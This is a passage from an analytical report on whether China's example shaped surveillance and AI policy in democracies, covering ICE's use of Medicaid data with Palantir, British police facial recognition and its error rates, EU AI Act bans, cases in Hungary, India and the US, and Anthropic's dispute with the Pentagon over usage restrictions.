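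Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data on the government's instruction. It said that its customers control their own data and its employees handle a customer's files only to help integrate and analyse them. Techdirt's *ICE Illegally Scooped Up Medicaid Data, Then Shared It With Palantir* (2026), an opinion piece, replies that deleting the original file does not necessarily remove its contents from every database that absorbed them. No public evidence shows that Palantir kept any of the data, but the states have no independent way to check.

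The dispute is now about who counts as unlawfully present. The Justice Department has asked Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a broader group, potentially every immigrant without permanent status. He has ordered the two sides to agree on the limits of his injunction. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he is unsure how it should apply to people who came as children and have temporary protection from deportation. Other records have less protection. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a New York judge declined to block a plan to share data on aid recipients with several agencies, finding that the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

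### ImmigrationOS and ELITE

ICE has run its investigations on Palantir's case management software since the 2010s and has spent more than $200 million on contracts with the company. In April 2025 it gave Palantir about $30 million more, without competitive bidding, to build ImmigrationOS. The system is supposed to help ICE decide whom to arrest first, track people who leave the country on their own, and manage each case from identification to removal.

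ICE justified skipping competitive bidding by saying the work was urgent and only Palantir could deliver it. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) says this might be lawful, since Palantir already knew ICE's systems. It also warns that each contract could become the reason for the next one, because only the existing supplier can build quickly on its own software.

Officers carry an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), whose exact contractual relation to ImmigrationOS is unclear. According to internal ICE material obtained by the news site 404 Media, the app maps potential deportation targets, compiles a file on each one and assigns a confidence score to the person's current address. It draws on government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet, and reportedly on address data from the federal health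 department. In Loftus (2026), *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, five ICE officials say that the app comes installed on every deportation officer's phone, and an officer hired in the recent surge says that new recruits can use it before they pass full background checks.

The Department of Homeland Security says that ELITE produces "normalized address data" (addresses in a consistent format) and that it is not the main basis for any decision with legal effects. The department therefore does not class it as "high-impact" AI, which would require stricter risk management. But an officer has testified under oath about using ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where many possible targets live close together.

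These two descriptions of the software are compatible, since a map of corrected addresses also shows where to send officers, but they differ over how much the output matters in practice. If officers use the map to choose a neighbourhood, they will also meet people who were never in the database, and no count of wrong flags will include the harm to those people. The public has no error rates for ELITE, which it would need to repeat the earlier calculation, and no explanation of how ELITE computes its scores. Loftus reports that the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires.

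It is also unclear whether ELITE breaks the matching law. Engelberg-Nolan and her co-authors suspect it may, because they found no public matching agreement and no sign that the people it targets had a chance to correct their data. But they say they cannot tell whether ELITE counts as a matching programme.

### Did officials draw on China?

The timing is evidence against Chinese influence, because the American government had used routine records against an unpopular minority long before the Xinjiang platform existed. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast. The law that ICE relied on for Medicaid data dates from 1952. The use of tax data for immigration purposes had come up by 1999, when an IRS memorandum stated that Congress would have to change the law first. ICE's main Palantir system also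 predates the Xinjiang platform.

There is also no obvious channel of influence from China, since the software, the contractor and the legal authorities are all American. Palantir has told investors that working with the Chinese Communist Party would conflict with its mission.

There is no sign that officials cited or studied China. In his order, Trump gives waste and fraud as the reasons, and the emails that emerged in the tax case are about current addresses and who could approve a request. The lack of any mention of China in internal emails is better evidence than its absence from public statements, although the courts have seen only part of the correspondence.

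Strong domestic explanations suggest that the transfers might have happened anyway. Trump had campaigned on mass deportation, and ICE needed addresses to make arrests. ICE first asked the IRS for data in February 2025, a month before the order on information silos, so the order did not start the process. Fraud control explains the order better than it explains the transfers, because catching a false Medicaid claim does not require sending the claimant's address to ICE. Existing contracts mostly explain why the work went to Palantir.

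The main change in the United States was the loss of safeguards, since ICE already had a purpose for the records and much of the software. The IRS abandoned its own rule against address-only requests, and the health department abandoned a promise to patients. Neither agency visibly drew on China's example, which supports the view that democracies adopt such practices for their own reasons. Courts then restored part of the protection, and the agencies had to defend their actions in detail. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a norm against this use of records still exists, though the administration is openly contesting it.

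### Estonia's data exchange

Estonia links its records more thoroughly than the United States and gives people more control over who sees them. Every resident has one identity number, which agencies use across government. Agencies keep separate databases, and since 2001 they have requested data from one another through a system called X-Road.

Suppose a woman in Estonia applies for a parental benefit. The benefits office asks the population register for the child's date of birth and the tax office for her earnings. Each sends only that item, and the servers on both sides sign and log the exchange. She does not have to supply the information again, because Estonian law forbids agencies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data. She can open a "data tracker" on the government's website to see which agencies have looked at her records. If an official had no good reason to look,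 she can complain to the data protection authority, which can impose fines.

If the Medicaid agency had used a system like Estonia's, ICE would have had to ask about particular people, and there would have been no file on millions of people to lose track of. Patients might also have seen the requests, though perhaps only later, because Estonian police can hide their queries during an investigation.

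Misuse is still possible under Estonia's X-Road. The tracker does not cover every database, and in 2021 a hacker downloaded about 286,000 identity photographs from a state system. The shared identity number would also make mass matching very easy if parliament permitted it, so the protection depends on law and on officials willing to enforce it. In 2025 President Alar Karis refused to sign an act that would have let the country's financial intelligence unit pool large amounts of personal data and search them for suspicious patterns, objecting that it did not sufficiently protect privacy.

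## Police facial recognition and social scoring in democracies

On the available counts, democracies are at least as likely as autocracies to use surveillance AI. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Feldstein (2019) found evidence that 75 of 176 countries used it. The users included 51 per cent of advanced democracies, 37 per cent of closed autocracies, and 41 per cent of each of the two groups in between. By 2022 his list had grown to 97 countries, and Feldstein and colleagues count 52 of them as democracies.

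The 51 per cent is the share of democracies that use the technology, while "52 of 97" is the share of users that are democracies, which depends partly on how many democracies exist. The 2022 update uses ratings from V-Dem, which counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies for 2021. By those counts, about 58 per cent of democracies and 50 per cent of autocracies were on the update's list of users.

Feldstein's small team built the index from news reports, company documents, academic papers and other public sources. They ranked the sources by reliability and used blog posts only when several sources agreed. They counted a country as a user if they found a smart city system, facial recognition or smart policing there. The 2022 version also covers social media monitoring, so some of the growth may come from the broader definition.

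The index cannot show whether authoritarian states influenced democracies, because it doesn't record when each country adopted a system or why. It is also a yes-or-no measure, so a country whose police have tried the software in one city counts the same as China. A free press probably makes a democracy's systems easier to find. Feldstein left out Hungary, Belarus and Turkmenistan, among others, because he could not verify the evidence.

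The Carnegie Endowment's global count of AI surveillance records some contact between Chinese companies and mature democracies. Marseille began working with ZTE in 2016 on a network of about a thousand cameras, and Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system in 2017. No newer count of similar scope seems to exist, and Carnegie's web page, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still sorts countries by democracy ratings from 2018 and 2019.

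### How live facial recognition works, and how often it is wrong

Britain has published more about its use of live facial recognition than most countries have. A camera films people as they walk past, and software turns each face into a numerical code and compares it with those of faces on a watchlist. Most watchlist pictures are custody photographs. If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts an officer, who looks at both pictures and decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police says its system immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone who doesn't match.

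A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, because the software has more chances to find an accidental resemblance. If *N* people walk past, the watchlist has *W* faces, and *p* is the chance that the software matches two different people, then

$$\text{expected false alerts} \approx N \times W \times p$$

The National Physical Laboratory, a government institute, tested the software that the Met and South Wales Police use. The letter *Minister Philp to Jess Phillips MP Criminal Justice Bill* gives the result as one false alert per 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one per 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000. Both figures imply that *p*, the chance of falsely matching a face to any one person on the watchlist, is about one in 60 million.

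On 29 December 2025, police in Manchester scanned 34,400 faces in the city centre in under four and a half hours, against a watchlist of 8,684. At the laboratory's rate, they should have had about five false alerts. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 11 alerts, none of them false, and three arrests. The chance of having no false alerts at that rate is less than 1 per cent, so the force was probably using better software or a stricter setting. A stricter setting also misses more wanted people, whom the register cannot include because the police do not know they walked past.

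Politicians have often argued about accuracy with figures that measure different things. In the House of Commons' *Automated Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2020), an opposition MP said that 93 per cent of supposed matches in the Met's trials had been wrong, and the minister replied that South Wales Police had found a one in 4,500 chance of a false alert. Both figures could be true of the same system. If 100,000 people pass the cameras, a rate of one in 4,500 gives about 22 false alerts. If the cameras also correctly identify two wanted people, 22 of the 24 alerts, or 92 per cent, are wrong.

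Both measures have improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or about one in 250,000. Big Brother Watch's *MPs debate police use of facial recognition for the first time* cites the group's 2023 finding that 89 per cent of all alerts had been wrong, but that total includes the early trials and is a poor guide to the current system.

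Racial bias is harder to dismiss. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts over one year were Black, and that the force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. A rough calculation suggests that it was: if 40 per cent of the people scanned had been Black, far more than their share of London's population, and false alerts fell on people at random, at least eight of the ten would be Black only about 1 per cent of the time. But the software may not be at fault, because a false alert requires a resemblance to somebody on the watchlist, and a list with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts about Black passers-by.

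Essex Police used different software. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that at one setting it correctly identified 94 per cent of Black men on the test watchlist but only 86 per cent of white men, so it was more likely to miss a wanted white man. The force stopped using the cameras while it looked into the disparity, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the data protection regulator.

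### Britain's path from trials to a new law

Leicestershire Police tried facial recognition at a music festival in 2015, and the Met followed at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. Parliament had passed no law on the technology. In the House of Commons' *Facial Recognition and the Biometrics Strategy* (2019), the MP Darren Jones complained that the police were relying on statutes written before the technology was mature, including one from 1984.

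The courts supplied some of the missing rules. South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, before Christmas in 2017 and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, because its policy did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased. Police could resume using the technology once they had written better rules, because the judges did not forbid it.

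The Met adopted such rules in September 2024, and two people challenged them. The system had mistaken Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother as he returned from a volunteer shift, and officers had threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The High Court upheld the policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy allows the cameras at crime hotspots, at protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court decided only whether the rules were clear enough.

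Police were already expanding their use of live facial recognition. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it tried cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, in south London. The trial led to 173 arrests from 470,000 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In a separate trial, the rail police spent £320,000 and scanned over 500,000 faces without making any arrests directly from a match, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The Met still planned to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

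The UK government opened a consultation in December 2025. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), ministers conceded that a Croydon resident would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and several local documents to understand the legal basis for the cameras on the high street. They counted ten forces that had used live facial recognition, though techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* puts the number at thirteen. They also said that the existing law did not give police enough confidence to use the technology "at significantly greater scale". The new law is therefore meant to help police expand their use of the technology as well as to limit it.

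The government published its plans on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (Home Office, 2026), it promised specific statutory powers for police and other public bodies, and a single independent oversight body to replace several existing roles. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) adds that this body could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. Developers or police would need to have the software independently tested for bias, and police would follow a legal code of practice. Businesses such as shops would get a separate code.

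The main limit on police may prove weak. The law would require use to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the Home Office says means that officers must believe wanted people could be present in an area. In central London, someone on a list of 10,000 could be present on any afternoon. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has promised some limits on what the cameras can be used for, saying that she would not expect police to use them over an unpaid parking fine (TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*).

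William Webster, who currently oversees police biometrics as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, who would approve each new technology, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote in mid-November. *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the bill will cover England and Wales.

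### The reasons British officials give

British ministers and police chiefs justify facial recognition as a way to fight crime, citing murderers, sex offenders and violence against women. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* also cites pressure on police resources. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that policing would fail unless it could "keep pace with criminals through technology" (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). The Home Office also reports that crime fell by 10.5 per cent in the Croydon pilot area, but it gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall might have had other causes.

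Neither the foreword to the 2025 consultation nor the November 2026 announcement mentions China. Ministers cited British precedents: police photographs from 1872, a conviction from fingerprints in 1902, temporary cameras in Trafalgar Square in the 1960s, and the first use of DNA in a criminal investigation in 1986. The omission proves little by itself, but Britain's early start makes Chinese influence unlikely. The Green peer Jenny Jones argued in a 2018 article on her website, *Big brother is putting faces to names*, that no other democracy had deployed the technology as fast and that China had only recently begun "normalising" it.

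Opponents of police facial recognition are the ones who bring up authoritarian countries. The Register (2019) quotes Jim Shannon, a Northern Irish MP, who told Parliament that China used facial recognition "to fence in villagers" in its far west. In a November 2024 debate, the Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy said that British surveillance was approaching levels acceptable only in "the most authoritarian of dictatorships". The expansion continued despite both warnings, although such criticism may have helped persuade the government that it needed a law.

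Rules from the EU's democracies have had a more traceable influence on the British debate. The civil liberties group Liberty asked the government to draw on the EU's AI Act and put a short list of permitted purposes into law. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned against copying the Act because its safeguards were vague and easy to get around.

### The EU's bans on real-time identification and social scoring

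The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, starts from a prohibition. Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places except for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

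A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and it may choose stricter rules. The Croydon cameras would probably have broken these rules, because police put them in a busy area to look for anyone on a general watchlist.

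The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's penalties since August 2025. But the Act exempts national security and allows police to search recorded footage under looser conditions. Crow's Nest reported in October 2026 that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments. It applies to AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did. A bank can still judge loan applicants by their record of repaying debts. A welfare office that treated people as likely fraudsters because of their social media activity would probably break the law.

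The EU AI Act's preamble justifies the ban on social scoring by citing the risk of discrimination and exclusion and the values of dignity and equality. The Act never names China, but many people assume that the EU wrote the ban with China in mind, and the timing fits. China published its social credit plan in 2014, and in June 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI recommended prohibiting the mass scoring of individuals. In a resolution of May 2022, while it was working on the Act, the European Parliament condemned authoritarian regimes that use AI to monitor and rank their citizens.

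Europe's own scandals could have led to restrictions even without China's example. In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a government system that linked records to flag people who might commit welfare fraud. Dutch tax officials had also wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, in some cases after software had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. China's example more plausibly explains why legislators banned social scoring outright, as they did with few other practices, and why they called it that.

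China has no nationwide citizen score, so if European legislators banned social scoring to avoid China's example, they were partly responding to an exaggerated account of it. The European ban on social scoring might not cover China's court blacklist, which doesn't need AI to assess people's behaviour.

The rules on facial recognition fit the idea less well. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, already contained exceptions for police. Parliament voted to remove them in June 2023, but national governments insisted on them and won most of them back that December. Although all the negotiators knew about Xinjiang, the governments still wanted police to have the technology, and they agreed to require judicial approval and limit its use to listed crimes.

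### Hungary's law on banned marches

In March 2025, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that broke its law against "promoting" homosexuality to children. The obvious target was the annual Budapest Pride march. Parliament also let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned assembly, and they could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police already had the technology under a 2015 law, but now they could use it for any petty offence.

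European law would hardly allow police to use facial recognition in real time to identify people at a Pride march, since attending one is not on the list of serious crimes. In Hungary, police were to send pictures to a forensic institute, which would compare them with official photographs. The AI Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes, but a search the following week would fall under looser rules. Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system was fast enough to break the ban, and asked the European Commission to act.

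The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with one of the largest crowds in its history, and police later said they would take no action against participants. The law therefore shows what a government was willing to authorise, but not how the law would work in practice.

Chinese and Hungarian ministers signed a security cooperation agreement in February 2024, but Russia is a more likely model for the new law, which Hungarian officials defended as child protection. Hungary's law on homosexuality and children resembles a Russian one from 2013, and Moscow's police had already used facial recognition against peaceful protesters. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of one such protester, a man who had carried a cardboard figure of an activist on the Moscow metro. No public record shows that Hungarian legislators studied either country's methods.

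Hungary was also a doubtful democracy by then. V-Dem had classified it as an electoral autocracy since 2018, so its law is poor evidence about what Britain or Germany might do. It does show that the EU's bans did not deter a member state from passing a law that at least came close to breaking them.

### India: from missing children to protesters

Delhi's police acquired facial recognition in 2018 to find missing children, after a case in the city's High Court. In December 2019 the *Indian Express* reported that the police had filmed protests against a new citizenship law and used the software to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister. Riots in the city killed 53 people the following February, most of them Muslims. Home Minister Amit Shah then told parliament that police had identified more than 1,100 people by comparing footage with driving licence and voter records.

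This is large-scale function creep that relied on routine data. Police in other cities have also expanded their use of the technology. Feldstein and colleagues describe sweeps in which officers scan faces in poor neighbourhoods where many Muslims and migrants live. India's 2023 data protection law offers little protection against such uses because it lets the government exempt its own agencies.

The evidence for Chinese influence is weak. Delhi's city government bought cameras from Hikvision, but an Indian company supplied the police software. Relations with China collapsed after a deadly border clash in June 2020, and India banned dozens of Chinese apps. It has since required security tests for cameras, largely out of concern about Chinese equipment, but has not set comparable limits on how its own police use them.

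Shah's defence was that the software saw only faces, not religion or clothing. He was answering a complaint about discrimination against Muslims. He did not treat the mass comparison of faces with voter records as something that needed a special excuse. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the norm against such searches was weaker in Delhi than in London, where ministers keep promising deletion and oversight. (Researchers also disagree about India. Its Polity score made it a mature democracy in these years, while V-Dem called it an electoral autocracy.)

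### American bans and reversals

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis followed. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

San Francisco's legislators wrote that facial recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring. They cited the history of surveillance of minorities and did not mention China. Boston passed its ban in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. A federal study had recently found that many algorithms confused Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones, and police in Detroit had arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, because of a false match. These domestic events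 explain the bans well enough without any influence from China.

Some of the bans did not last. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, as violent crime rose, its council allowed police to use it to investigate serious offences. In 2021, Virginia's legislature effectively banned local police from using it, then permitted it again the next year with accuracy requirements. California let a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

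Police have also found ways around the rules. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending police live alerts about wanted people, although the city's 2022 rules allowed searches only for particular suspects. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025. Police did not need to get these ideas from China, because the cameras were already on local shops and bars.

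American cities thus restricted facial recognition and then partly lifted the restrictions within a few years. The reversals followed local crime, which is also the most common reason governments elsewhere give for buying cameras. China's example probably didn't give cities a strong reason to keep their bans, since they loosened them when Xinjiang was constantly in the news and that reason should have been strongest.

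### Whether thinking about China changes public support

*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany. Respondents were more likely to accept the technology if they associated it with convenience and security, and less likely if they associated it with surveillance.

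This survey compared countries and did not test whether thinking about China changes British or German respondents' views. German caution may owe more to memories of the East German secret police than to surveillance in Xinjiang. High acceptance in China is also hard to interpret, because people there may hesitate to criticise a government programme, and online surveys miss many poorer and older people.

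Newer British surveys also seem to lack a direct question about whether people see police facial recognition as a step towards Chinese methods. The Home Office surveyed 3,920 adults in England and Wales and found that two in three supported police use of the technology. The ICO found that people most wanted rules on accuracy (53 per cent), followed by proper training for officers (35 per cent) and safeguards against bias (33 per cent). These concerns are about how well British police use the technology, and do not suggest that most people connect it with China.

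The closest experiment took place in China, where Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) surveyed 750 college students for *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*. Students who read about the social credit system's potential for repression became less supportive of it, while reading about its benefits for social order made no difference. The effect may not carry over to democracies, because these students were reading about their own government. A British voter may decide that Chinese abuses have no bearing on the Metropolitan Police.

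A better experiment would randomly divide respondents in a democracy into three equal groups. One would read about surveillance in Xinjiang, one would read about surveillance in a different democracy, and one would read nothing, before all three were asked about cameras in their own city. If the Xinjiang group was less supportive than the others, that would mean China served as a warning, while greater support for a limited system would mean the comparison with Xinjiang made it look moderate.

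The second effect remains a plausible guess until someone tests it. British officials have not needed to claim that their cameras are milder than China's, and their own earlier programmes are a more useful comparison. In the 2026 case, the claimants argued that live facial recognition had become more intrusive since the Bridges ruling. The judges replied that its place among police powers had not fundamentally changed. The court's baseline was the earlier use of a camera van in Cardiff, so no one needed to mention Xinjiang.

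The evidence that China's example encouraged police in mature democracies to adopt facial recognition is very weak. There is better evidence that it made democracies more restrained, but this comes mainly from the EU's ban on social scoring, which few European governments were eager to practise under that name. Where police badly wanted a tool, such as live facial recognition, opponents could cite China as a vivid example but rarely won the vote.

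## Effects on the governance of advanced AI

China's example may matter more for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) than it has for police cameras. Governments are still writing the rules for advanced AI, and many officials see its development as a race with China. Politicians can cite China when they argue against limits at home. Laws and treaties can exempt the agencies most likely to conduct surveillance, and governments can punish companies that refuse to help. Distrust over surveillance might also keep rivals from reaching agreements on catastrophic risks, while the models make mass surveillance cheaper.

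### Rivalry as an argument against limits

In 2018 the US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it on AI and defence. The privacy group EPIC later sued for the commission's records and obtained NSCAI's slide deck *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019). The slides argue that America leads in inventing technology but China adopts it faster because it has fewer old systems to replace, a huge market and a supportive government. Companies then improve their products by watching how so many people use them.

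One of the slides' main examples is surveillance, which they call "a killer application for deep learning" because police contracts pay the initial cost of development and the company can then sell the same software to offices and shops. Beraja and colleagues later measured much the same process. In medical AI, according to the slides, Beijing can remove regulatory barriers, while health-privacy law and drug regulators hold up American projects. The slides warn that China could end up setting many of the rules for how countries use AI.

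The slides describe China and do not recommend mass surveillance, though a reader could easily conclude from them that privacy law is causing the United States to lose its lead. One slide lists ways social credit could become "draconian", including data integration across government and companies, and others correct exaggerated Western accounts of it. EPIC (2020) called the document an unattributed report. Parts of it seem to come from a presentation for Google staff, since one slide includes the warning that competitors "won't always look like other search engines". (Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, chaired the commission.) The slides are therefore weak evidence of what the government believed. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged heavy spending to stay ahead of China but also stronger privacy oversight of security agencies that use AI.

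Companies and officials have since cited the rivalry more directly in arguing against AI regulation. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". A month later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the federal government for relief from "overly burdensome state laws", arguing that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with them. President Trump described a race with adversaries for supremacy in his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

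These statements concern copyright, safety rules and the powers of American states rather than surveillance, so the idea that the same argument will weaken limits on surveillance is an inference. The argument's premise is also questionable, since China has strict AI rules of its own. In addition, police video is much more useful for training facial recognition than for training language models, and American companies built the leading language models without it.

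The rivalry argument also often fails. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had warned about China. Others see China as a reason to limit AI. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Vance himself warned in Paris about cheap surveillance cameras from authoritarian countries.

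### What the national security exemptions permit

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor operates them.

Suppose the domestic security service of an EU country believes that extremists will join a march. It identifies people in the crowd with live facial recognition and uses a language model to rank them by how radical their public posts seem. If the service does this purely for national security, the EU AI Act's ban on real-time identification does not apply, nor does its requirement that a court or independent authority approve each use. If the service later lends the system to police looking for shoplifters, the Act applies to that use. Cases between these two are harder to classify because a government usually decides for itself what threatens national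 security.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only military systems. National governments added an exemption for national security in December 2022. They relied on an older clause in the EU's treaties that makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the exemption can be explained without Chinese influence.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. It excludes national defence altogether. Each government can apply the convention's obligations directly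 to private companies or take other measures to the same end.

Despite these exemptions, the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to security services. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards. In 2020, the EU's highest court ruled that governments must follow EU privacy law when they order phone companies to hand over data, even when they cite national security. Without an exemption, some governments would probably have refused to accept the AI rules.

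But people can rarely challenge surveillance they do not know about, and the British case took almost eight years. Poland and Hungary bought the spyware Pegasus while bound by human rights law. The exemption removes the duties that the AI Act would have required agencies to meet beforehand.

The exemptions may also weaken Europe's case against China's surveillance of Xinjiang, which Chinese officials justify as a defence against terrorism. European diplomats can correctly reply that their countries have independent courts, which is an important difference, but they can no longer say that the AI Act forbids the practice outright. Any claim that this has emboldened a government would be a guess.

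### Anthropic's two restrictions

A developer can also set its own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep two such limits in its dealings with the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were contractual promises, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

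In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged drafts for three months. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts for AI.

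Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways "existing law was not written to address".

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the law already prohibited everything Anthropic was worried about, the restriction would have changed little for the Pentagon. But American agencies can buy phone-location data from commercial brokers, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it used such data without a warrant. An agency could use a model to combine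 millions of these records without breaking the law, and most people would call that mass surveillance. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), wrote to the appeals court about how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it.

Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. This is a serious democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. It is strongest where Congress has written a clear rule, but Anthropic was complaining that Congress had not written one.

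Michael also objected on practical grounds. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working in a crisis. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use. Lin found no evidence that the company had ever tried to stop an operation.

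### The ultimatum and the rulings

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred the military's contractors from doing any business with it. Parloff (2026), who covered a later hearing, calls the designation unprecedented.

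The case went to two courts because the government relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the second ruling and quotes the opinion at length.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
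|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement provision that dates from 2010 | A supply chain security law of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
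| Result | Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans | The judges upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

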